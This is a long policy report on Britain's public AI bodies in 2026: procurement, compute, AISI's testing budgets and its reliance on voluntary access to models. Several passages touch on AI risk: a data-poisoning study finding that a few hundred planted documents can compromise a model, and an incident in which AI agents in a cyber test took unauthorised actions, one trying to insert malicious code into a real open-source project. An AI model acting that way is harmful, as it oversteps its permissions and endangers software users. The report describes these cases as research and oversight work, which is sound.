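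The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) also rejects a national frontier model, calling the idea "a mistake" because Britain lacks the money and scale. It recommends a public laboratory that would adapt open models for British needs, such as healthcare and science, and build tools that departments could share. The laboratory would grow out of the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, an existing team of government engineers. It would cost far less than training a frontier model from scratch, but it would depend on other countries to keep publishing models worth adapting.

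### How defenders answer those who want more

The fund's leaders never set out to make Britain self-sufficient, or to succeed by "outspending larger economies", as Sovereign AI put it in May 2026. In a separate paper that July, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) said three years of work by Conservative and Labour governments had given the new Prime Minister many of the tools he needed, and included Fractile and OLIX among its examples. Chatham House writes that AISI gives Britain an international standing "that capital cannot buy".

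The government also plans to support AI outside the three bodies. In June 2026 it announced a £1.1 billion package for AI hardware, according to Koopman (2026), in *Labour bets £1.1bn on Britain's AI chip race*. Vaizey (2026), in *How many government AI initiatives is too many?*, welcomed the fund but asked for the government's many separate schemes to be better coordinated. As a minister, Vaizey had once suggested merging some of the digital technology bodies set up by his department and another, but the other department refused.

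### Who wins government AI contracts

Both kinds of critic want the state to use its power as a customer. The data company Tussell's *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker* (Piggott, 2026) counts 2,224 AI contracts worth £5.2 billion between January 2018 and October 2026. American suppliers won the largest share, but one contract strongly affects the figures. In 2021 the Met Office, the national weather service, gave Microsoft a £1 billion supercomputing contract.

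| Supplier's home country | Value since 2018 | Share of the total | Share without the Met Office contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | £2.28 billion | 44% | 30% |
| Britain | Just under £2.2 billion | 42% | 52% |
| Other | About £0.7 billion | 14% | 17% |

A few months earlier, American suppliers were ahead by almost £1 billion. That is a sudden change, given that public bodies signed only about £1.5 billion of AI contracts in 2026 up to October. Tussell may have changed how it classifies some suppliers.

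The British total does not show how much goes to young AI companies. The large accountancy firms KPMG and EY and the National Physical Laboratory, a public body, together won £577 million. If Tussell counts all three as British, that sum is about a quarter of the British total. Joe Hill of the think tank Re:State said in Think Digital Partners' *UK public sector's £3.45 billion AI spend* (2025) that the government was mostly buying technical support and that many contracts had gone to firms that do not specialise in AI.

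Tussell finds AI contracts by searching their titles and descriptions for certain words, so its figures also leave out some of the dependence on America. A British supplier may run an American model on Amazon's computers and still count as British. UKTN's *The UK's AI future depends on more than compute* (2026) gives an estimate of £8 billion for all government contracts with large American technology companies.

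Even so, the figures support the market-first critics on public procurement. In the first ten months of 2026, public bodies signed AI contracts worth about three times the fund's original lifetime budget. If a tenth of that business moved to British start-ups, they would receive about £150 million in revenue without giving up any shares. A young company can also use a paying customer as evidence to others that its product works.

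But government purchasing is often closed to newcomers. Public bodies have signed more than 280 AI deals, worth more than £500 million in total, without competition since Labour took office in July 2024, according to Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026). The law allows direct awards in some circumstances, but they usually favour suppliers that officials already know. Tim Flagg, who leads the trade body UKAI, said in City AM's *UK AI plans fall short without backing home firms, warns UKAI* that Britain does not need to build everything itself as long as its companies can compete for public work.

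In March 2026 the government told departments to prioritise British AI suppliers because of the technology's importance to national security (CSIS, *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*). Turobov's *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?* (2025) had called for a stronger rule, a compulsory and rising quota for British suppliers in public AI purchasing, to build domestic capacity. A quota would give British companies reliable demand, but departments might have to pay more for worse products. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) suggests a lighter approach, asking buyers to assess whether a contract builds British abilities or deepens dependence. It also recommends using competition law to stop large suppliers from locking customers in, which should appeal to anyone who wants open markets.

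### How the £100 million competition works

The fund runs the Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme, which opened on 31 August 2026 and is the government's main attempt to use contracts to develop British AI companies. A public body describes a problem, and start-ups and other small or medium-sized companies registered in Britain propose solutions. The fund's staff, the departments involved and independent experts judge the proposals. The winners build a version that the public body can test in real conditions.

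| Problem | Public partner | First winner |
|---|---|---|
| Raise productivity in the NHS | Department of Health and Social Care | None announced by 2 December |
| Make AI computing more efficient | Business department and ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab | Doubleword, £2 million |
| Connect AI and data across defence systems | Ministry of Defence | Arondite, £3.1 million |
| Manage the risks of AI agents | National Cyber Security Centre | None announced by 2 December |

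Two terms matter most to a small company. The government can pay some of the money in advance, which helps a start-up that cannot fund months of work before its first payment. Companies also keep the intellectual property they create, so they can sell the product to others. Taxpayers, however, may pay for a product's development and then pay again for the state to use it. HM Treasury says the first competitions will also test whether this way of buying works.

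The October Budget added £80 million, for a total of £180 million. This is probably why the Treasury and the Cabinet Office give different figures for the fund's increase. Without the money for contracts, the fund would have about £560 million.

The first two awards, described in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), are sensible answers to the fear of dependence, and neither requires Britain to train a frontier model. Arondite will let the armed forces change the AI models they use without replacing the systems underneath, so no single supplier can exploit their dependence on it. Doubleword will spend 18 months giving government access to open-weight models on British infrastructure, and aims to halve the cost of each unit of output. Clegg and the Tony Blair Institute have both recommended using open models in this way.

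The awards are less convincing as help for companies the public sector has overlooked, because the Royal Navy already used Arondite's software and Doubleword had already received time on a public supercomputer. A successful trial also does not guarantee a large order. If departments return to their usual suppliers once the trials end, the scheme will have funded good demonstrations but changed little about how government buys AI.

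### The disputed questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk a government should take with public money. Much of it depends on questions that evidence could help to answer:

- How far do the public bodies trail private companies in money, computing power and staff? A large gap supports those who want more spending only if the bodies need to close it to do their jobs.
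- Are models a few months behind the best good enough for most public services? If so, open models and computers in Britain offer much of the independence that a national frontier model would, at a fraction of the cost.
- How likely is a long loss of access to American AI? The limits of 2026 were temporary, and a longer interruption would do more damage.
- Would faster grid connections and planning decisions bring more AI companies to Britain than public investment does?
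- Will companies keep letting AISI test their unreleased models voluntarily, or does it need the legal powers that some critics demand?
- Do companies with public investors grow faster, and stay British longer, than they would have with private money alone?
- Will departments place large orders with the start-ups whose products they have tested?
- Can expert public bodies keep their staff and independence when ministers and budgets change?
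- Do companies and ministers act on what these bodies find?

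## How public AI capability compares with that of private companies

The British state has far less money and computing power than the companies whose models it tests. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in February 2026 that it expected to spend between $175 billion and $185 billion that year on data centres and other long-term assets. That is about 2,000 times AISI's planned budget of £60 million a year. Part of Alphabet's spending has little to do with AI models, because its machines also run its search engine, YouTube and a cloud business, but no reasonable adjustment for this would close the gap.

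The gap between public and private spending matters less for testing models than for building them. A public body can test a model with a tiny fraction of what the developer spent, but a government that wants to build its own has to spend much closer to that amount.

### Money, computing power, staff and models

| | Money | Computing power | Staff | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £60 million a year, plus £120 million promised in October 2026 | Time on Isambard-AI | More than 100 technical staff | Has tested more than 30 built by others |
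| ARIA | £220 million in 2026/27, for all subjects | Test racks in its Scaling Inference Lab | 86 in March 2026 | None of its own |
| Sovereign AI Fund | About £560 million in total | Up to 1 million GPU-hours per company on public machines | A small investment team | None of its own |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | £225 million to build | 5,448 processors | About 35 | Researchers have used it to train UK-LLM |
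| Dawn, Cambridge | – | About 1,000 processors | – | – |
| CAISI, United States | $10 million (£7 million) in 2026 | – | – | None |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million (£27 million) over five years | – | – | None |
| Anthropic | Raised $30 billion in February 2026 | Up to 1 million Google chips under a deal of October 2025 | Thousands in all | Claude |
| OpenAI | Raised $122 billion in its latest fundraising | About 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 | Thousands in all | GPT |
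| Google | $175–185 billion of capital spending expected in 2026 | Designs its own AI chips | – | Gemini |

The money column mixes several kinds of figure, so it is only a guide to scale. OpenAI and Anthropic announce what they raise more readily than what they spend. The money they raise may have to last for years, but they also spend revenue from customers.

HM Treasury announced the extra £120 million for AISI without saying which years it covers. Spread over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise AISI's budget to £100 million a year. The government now also funds AI security work outside AISI. According to Koopman, the October Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls, and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

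ARIA's current budget of £220 million covers every subject it funds. Safeguarded AI, Scaling Compute and the Scaling Inference Lab together come to about £160 million. Spread over four years, that would be about £40 million a year, less than a fifth of the budget. ARIA's total AI spending is higher because it also funds projects on AI that runs experiments.

The government's larger sums go to computers and companies. DSIT (2026) planned to raise its Digital Economy Unit's budget by £150.3 million in 2026/27, mainly to expand the AI Research Resource and fund Sovereign AI, including its investments. The increase is two and a half times AISI's yearly budget.

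AISI is large, however, compared with other governments' testing bodies. The American one, CAISI, received $10 million for 2026, according to *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026). A further $45 million went to AI research at NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Some of that money also pays for evaluations, so the real gap between AISI and CAISI is probably smaller than eight to one. Canada's institute has about £5 million a year.

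Staff figures are the hardest to compare. AISI has perhaps one technical specialist for every few dozen people at a leading laboratory, but the laboratory's staff work on products, sales and infrastructure as well as research, while AISI's specialists can spend all their time on risks.

### Isambard-AI and the AI Research Resource

Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol switched on in July 2025, is the largest machine in the AI Research Resource (AIRR). It uses Nvidia "superchips", which each combine a GPU with an ordinary processor and cost about £25,000, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. At that price, the 5,448 chips account for about £136 million, or 60% of the machine's cost.

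Anthropic can use up to a million chips under its deal with Google, more than 180 times as many as Isambard-AI has. Companies like OpenAI measure their capacity in electricity instead. If each Isambard-AI processor needs about a kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, the whole machine uses around 5.4 megawatts, and OpenAI had roughly 350 times that capacity in 2025.

Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. If it ran without a break, it would supply 47.7 million GPU-hours a year, or about 48,000 for each project. That is enough to run 65 GPUs for a month, a generous amount for a university team but very little for an AI company. Every call for applications has drawn more requests than the machine could meet. The Sovereign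 AI Fund's largest award, a million GPU-hours, is about 2% of the machine's annual capacity.

Some research that needed a machine this large is directly useful to the state. AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, used Isambard-AI to study "data poisoning", in which someone plants corrupted documents in a model's training data. A few hundred documents were enough to compromise a model, far fewer than the researchers expected. The study required control over the training data, so AISI could not have learned this by testing a finished product over the internet. A testing body therefore needs some capacity to train models, even if it never releases one.

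The UK government plans to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030, to 420 exaflops. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. The government says that the country's AI capacity rose from 2 exaflops to 21 in 2025. That figure probably counts operations on less precise numbers, which chips perform faster, so it overstates the speed available for most training. Divided among Isambard-AI's processors, 21 exaflops would be nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second each, about four times what such a chip manages in the arithmetic most often used for training.

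By January 2026 the UK government had committed £2 billion to the expansion, less than Alphabet expected to spend in a week. That month the government also said it would increase Cambridge's computing capacity sixfold by the spring. If Isambard-AI supplies nearly all of the present 21 exaflops, each exaflop cost about £10.7 million, and another 399 at the same price would cost £4.3 billion. The £2 billion will therefore be enough only if the price of computing power falls by more than half. That is likely by 2030, since each generation of chips provides more computing power for the money.

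### Could Britain train a frontier model on its own machine?

Training a model takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, so a rough answer needs only a few figures. Each of Isambard-AI's processors can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the precision usual for training. In practice processors spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, and 40% of the maximum is a reasonable rate for a large run. The machine would then achieve:

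5,448 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

A run of 10²⁶ operations would take:

10²⁶ / (2.2 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 4.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or 531 days

One run would occupy the entire machine for about a year and a half. It would use some 69 million GPU-hours, worth about £139 million at £2 an hour.

A run of that size is more than enough for a frontier model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. On arithmetic alone, Britain already owns a machine that could have trained one of the world's best models. If all 420 exaflops planned for 2030 were in one place, the run would take less than four weeks by the same method of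 counting.

Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to recent gains in ability. Anthropic does not publish its best methods, so a British team that used the same amount of computation with published methods would get a weaker model. To do better, it would first have to rediscover what Anthropic knows.

The length of the run is also a serious problem. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If Isambard-AI had started a 531-day run on the day GPT-5 came out, it would still have been running after GPT-6.2 Astra's launch, with a design chosen 15 months earlier. The machine's 4,000 users would have been unable to use it during the run.

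The final run is also only part of the work:

- **Experiments.** Researchers try many ideas on smaller models and discard most of them. If these trials took twice as much computing power as the final run, the whole project would need Isambard-AI for nearly four and a half years.
- **Data.** A developer needs a huge collection of text and code, much of it filtered or specially written, and tasks on which the model can practise after its initial training.
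- **Staff.** The 35 people at Bristol's supercomputing centre keep the machine running for others. A frontier model would need a separate team of researchers and engineers, several of whom would have to know how to manage a run on thousands of chips.
- **Users.** A finished model needs processors for as long as people use it, so success would itself take capacity away from the next model.

Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits this list. The companies' advantage comes more from being able to pay for hundreds of failed ideas before a large training run, and for serving millions of customers afterwards, than from being able to pay for the run itself.

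Isambard-AI's size is better suited to projects such as UK-LLM, led by University College London, which used it to train language models that support Welsh, Cornish and other languages that the large international models often neglect, and to do specialised work on English case law. The Bristol centre is also preparing a service that will run finished models for a wide range of users. If the UK lost access to American AI for a long time, this service would be more useful than a training run that finished 18 months later.

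### Why testing is so much cheaper than building

A 2,000-to-one gap in spending is a poor measure of whether AISI can do its job, because testing a finished model requires none of the data or failed experiments behind it. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successful runs on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, cost around $2,000 in total at the median price of $168 per run. The training run above would cost £139 million, excluding the pay of the people who design it.

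The ratio is also misleading in the other direction. AISI has to keep up with several developers, and a test that was adequate for one generation of models may be too short for the next. An evaluation usually stops after a fixed number of tokens and counts any unfinished task as a failure. As models become able to work for longer, the results of a test with a low token limit increasingly reflect that limit rather than the model's ability.

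The AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) that officials may underestimate a model's capabilities if they rely on tests with small compute budgets when deciding whether it is safe to release. MLex reported the warning in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). In March, AISI and the private tester Irregular had already found that larger budgets raised success rates on cyber tasks and that newer models gained more from them.

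### How AISI measured the effect of larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the experiments. The researchers ran six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model had ten attempts at every task and could submit new answers during an attempt, but it learned whether each answer was right in only five of the attempts. When a model's working memory filled up, software replaced the earlier steps with a summary so that the model could continue.

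The researchers then compared success at the budgets that published tests usually allow with success at their own, much larger ones.

| Tasks | Usual budget, in tokens | AISI's budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (technical work on a computer) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
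| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 (on the test's own scale) |

The results are more mixed than AISI's public briefing suggests. The briefing reports a rise of about 25% on the two sets of software tasks when the token budget increases from 1 million to 10 million. But many testers already allow more than 1 million, and McFadyen and colleagues found little further gain beyond the largest budgets in common use. In medicine, extra tokens made almost no difference, even though the usual budget is tiny. The gain in mathematics is large but uncertain, because it rests on only 12 tasks and varied widely between models.

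The evidence is strongest in cybersecurity, which matters most for AISI. The team used existing results from ten models on 71 short tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. It also used existing results from five models on The Last Ones, the 32-step range, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. All ten models were still improving on the short tasks when they reached the limit. Models solved about 8% of these tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, and no model completed The Last Ones when limited to fewer than 30 million.

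Larger token budgets also make AI seem to improve faster. AISI estimates the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, this rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to around four hours with 50 million. For the best models, it rose from roughly two hours to 14. AISI had estimated that the length doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget. For models released in the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. Applying that increase to the earlier estimate would give a doubling about every three months, though AISI fitted the two trends to different periods.

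Tests with small token budgets miss the longest tasks first, because a task that takes a person longer usually takes a model more tokens. According to AISI, the number of tokens rises with human time raised to a power of between 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long would need five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's illustration is steeper, with thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. An hour is only 60 times as long as a minute, so these figures should be read as rough orders of magnitude, but they suggest that a budget that suits an hour-long task will be far too small for a week-long one.

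Extra tokens, however, help most when a model can check its own work. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each was right, but only 9.3 when it did not. The model received this feedback in all the cyber tests, which is reasonable because an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked. The cyber results would be a poor guide to a task such as planning a biological experiment, where feedback may take weeks to arrive.

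### What thorough testing would cost

A higher token limit would cost AISI very little relative to its £60 million a year. Suppose a million tokens costs $1 and a model attempts each of the 71 short cyber tasks five times. AISI would then spend at most about $890 per model with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and $17,750 with a limit of 50 million.

Testing a model becomes expensive when the tasks would take a person weeks. AISI cites a test by the research group Epoch AI in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild a single piece of software. A hundred tasks of that length, with five attempts each, would cost up to $500,000 per model. If AISI tested ten models a year in three areas of risk, it could cost $15 million (about £11 million), nearly a fifth of its original yearly budget. Falling prices would reduce this cost, but models can also handle increasingly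 long tasks.

AISI is likely to run short of staff and time before it runs short of money for tokens. It spent five months building the Zero Energy range, and staff have to read the records of what a model did there. GPT-6 Astra's median run on the range lasted 42.6 hours, which leaves little time for testing if a developer wants to release a model the following week.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is trying to avoid running every test with a large computing budget. It is working on ways to predict from smaller runs how a model would perform with a large budget, and to find the smallest budget that still gives a meaningful result. It has also released a free tool, optstop, that helps testers use computing power where it will yield the most information. If the predictions prove reliable, AISI could reserve the largest tests for models that seem close to a dangerous ability.

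Developers could also meet some of the costs. HM Treasury says OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, compared with £100 million of public money. The credits cost the companies less than their face value, but they would cover a very large amount of testing. They also make the lab dependent on two of the companies whose products it may need to judge.

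### What each level of spending can support

With £5 million to £10 million a year, roughly what Canada's institute and CAISI receive, a government can employ a small team of experts to examine selected models, help write standards and take part in joint tests with other countries. The team would struggle to test every important release in several areas or to build its own realistic ranges.

AISI's £60 million is enough to test most leading models in depth, publish tools that others use and run experiments on small models of its own. The October funding should let it keep up as tests become longer, at least for a few years. None of this would bring Britain close to building a frontier model, but AISI does not need one for its work.

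For a few hundred million pounds, the state can own a machine like Isambard-AI. Such a machine supports university research, specialised models and start-ups' early experiments, and it could keep a limited number of public services running on open-weight models if foreign suppliers cut off access. The Sovereign AI Fund has a similar amount to spend, enough to help companies start but not to finance their growth.

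The £2 billion expansion would make a single training run of 10²⁶ operations practical by 2030, provided the government put enough of the new processors in one place. Britain could then train a capable national model if it also hired the team and gathered the data. It could not expect that model to stay near the frontier, because the companies will have advanced further by 2030 and will keep training new models.

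Staying near the frontier would take a much larger budget. The £20 billion that British technology executives asked for in September 2026 is about 15% of what Alphabet expected to invest that year. It might pay for a serious national laboratory for several years, but the laboratory would still have to learn methods that private companies keep secret, and most of the people who know those methods already work for the companies.

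## Whether testing can rest on companies' voluntary cooperation

AISI has the money to test most leading models, but it can test an unreleased one only if the developer agrees to share it. Supporters of this arrangement say companies cooperate because AISI finds real flaws, keeps their secrets and cannot punish them. Critics say a company can withdraw as soon as the tests become inconvenient. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, as writing in September 2026 that a body in this position "has no teeth".

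Newton-Rex was responding to news that Anthropic had released a powerful model without giving it to AISI. Later that month, it emerged that the White House had asked American developers to withhold new models from British testers. Until then, the debate had mostly been about whether companies would keep their word, and few people had planned for the American government asking them not to.

### How AISI gets access

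Companies first made promises to a group of governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, where OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others signed a non-binding agreement to let partner governments evaluate their models before release, as Tech Monitor reported. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and define the risks they would consider intolerable. They also agreed to consider, "as appropriate", evaluations by outsiders such as their "home governments", which for most of the leading developers means the American government.

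Britain then made its own agreements with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. These are memorandums of understanding, which record both sides' intentions but can't be enforced in court. They also cover investment and the use of AI in public services, among other subjects, so a company that fell out with the AI Security Institute (AISI) might put other business with the government at risk. AISI has a separate research agreement with Google DeepMind, and it promises "priority access to top models" in its recruitment material.

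CAISI, the American testing body, also relies on agreements. NIST, the agency that houses it, has announced deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. But the American government can also restrict exports of a model, which gives companies a strong reason to cooperate, and Britain has no comparable power.

Companies can voluntarily give government testers extensive access. According to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government testers models at several stages of development, versions never released to the public, internal security information and data on the classifiers that filter out dangerous requests. Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings. AISI also tests some models with safety filters switched off, because otherwise the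 results would partly reflect the filters rather than the model's abilities.

AISI has no right to any of this, or to a minimum period for testing. Its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted only four days. It also cannot require a company to provide a copy of a model's weights, or to let it inspect a model that the company uses only internally.

### Which models AISI has tested before release

Companies cooperated little at first. In April 2024, almost six months after Bletchley, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release testing. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without such testing. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Politico that pre-release testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Cooperation improved that summer.

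| Release | Model | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude 3 | No |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes |
| Late 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 | Yes, jointly with the American institute |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No, AISI reportedly received it after launch |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Tested while Anthropic withheld it from general release |
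| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Tested by July, despite American limits on who could use it |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | No |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Yes |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly withheld at the White House's request |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Yes |

The main dispute before 2026 was over Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises by launching the model without publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it had kept its promises and that AISI had tested the model, but TIME reported that AISI had received it only after the launch. The Seoul text was vague enough for both sides to claim they were right.

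The table is incomplete because AISI does not publish a full list of its tests. A minister told the Lords in November 2025 that the total was more than 30 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025), but that figure does not separate tests before release from later ones, so outsiders cannot work out how often companies have refused.

### Why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from AISI before launch, which is true only if one excludes the difficult early months and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that METR, an American non-profit, did independently test the model's ability to speed up AI research, and that its results supported Anthropic's own assessment.

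Fable 5.1, the version for general use, is the same model with stricter safeguards, so AISI could still learn something from testing it. But the two versions differ mainly in their safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, the subjects where AISI most needs to test the model without safeguards.

Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. One possible reason is an incident at AISI. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cyber test. AISI had deliberately given the AI agents internet access, and they had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the test's 122 runs. Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project, but a person rejected the code before it did any harm. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls.

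The American government is the more likely explanation. In June it temporarily restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and by mid-July it was dictating which companies could use new models, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it said it was working with the government to expand access to partners in other countries. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says that a White House order led Anthropic to restrict the model.

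### The White House request and its reversal

On 24 September, Politico revealed that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An unnamed senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and justified the request by saying "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Kelly (2026) linked the request to the three models the companies had launched on 22 September, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

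The request was for Britain to wait until the American review had ended, though some reports called it a ban. In practice the difference may be small, because if a company launches a model as soon as that review ends, AISI loses the period in which the developer can most easily fix what it finds. The official also said the policy applied to every new frontier model, yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only three weeks earlier. Either the Americans had finished reviewing that model sooner, or the policy was less consistent than the official claimed.

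On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately answered Reuters's questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The November tests are better evidence that access had returned, because they included unreleased models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

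*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), an article for Tech Policy Press, says that AISI's way of working "has been under threat" and that access returned after 17 days. The first claim is fair. The 17 days run from Politico's report to The Telegraph's, but the interruption began at least as early as the launch of Mythos 5.1, which makes it 40 days. Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so 40 days is between a fifth and a third of the time defenders have before anyone can download a similar model.

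Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 in September a "worrying precedent" and noted that because AISI has more capacity than CAISI, the decision also reduced the total amount of testing. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more such decisions. He argued that America increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see a British-led network of testing institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious". The October reversal counts against his forecast, but American policy changed twice in a few weeks and could change again.

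Later that month, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article in Parliament's magazine The House, whether AISI was still fit for purpose. Taylor credited it with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress, but described its path as "delicate" amid growing calls for regulation. AISI's results in November suggest that it still informs governments well when it has access to the models, but restraining companies, as some critics want it to do, would require a different kind of body.

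Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should depend less on early access to new models. It could help set standards for the British firms that check AI systems, and work with ARIA on ways to verify what AI agents do. This would give its staff useful work if access were interrupted again, but ministers would still lose early warning of what a new model can do.

### The promised AI bill

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). Late that year Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said that the voluntary agreements were working but that the leading developers needed a legal duty. According to press reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the two main parts of the planned bill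 would make the companies' existing promises binding and turn AISI into a separate public body at arm's length from ministers.

The government has neither consulted on frontier AI nor introduced an AI bill. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* reports that a parliamentarian who asked when the consultation would happen received only a general statement about regulation. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) notes that the King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's programme of new laws, contained no AI bill.

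In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligence in Britain. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers would not support the ban but said they were "exploring" narrower action on national security. ControlAI also wants AISI to become a regulator that can enforce safety standards.

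At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and its copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) explains that a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the owners, but that this is not a ban on training. In any case, this argument about models built in Britain does not address AISI's difficulty, which is with models built in America.

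In October the government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere and test their systems. The following month, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed ten weaknesses in British rules, including a "lack of statutory powers for model access" and the absence of a power to stop a dangerous system. Seven of the committee's 11 members are Labour MPs, so the demand for powers does not come only from campaigners and the opposition.

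Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, rejected compulsory independent testing on 6 December. He told the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models, and that this was "not something any one country could" pass (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, 2026). He also pointed to the concentration of frontier development in America and China (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). Two and a half years after the manifesto, Britain has no AI bill, and compulsory testing was the most important measure one might have contained.

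### What the European Union and American states can demand

The European Union has gone much further. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can ask the developer of a general-purpose model for documents and, if these are not enough, for access to the model itself. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before each launch, so even the European system does not guarantee a test before release.

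California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents. New York passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027. Neither state can require a company to hand over a model for testing.

| Authority | Can it demand access to a model? | Can it restrict or withdraw one? | Maximum fine |
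|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | No | No | None |
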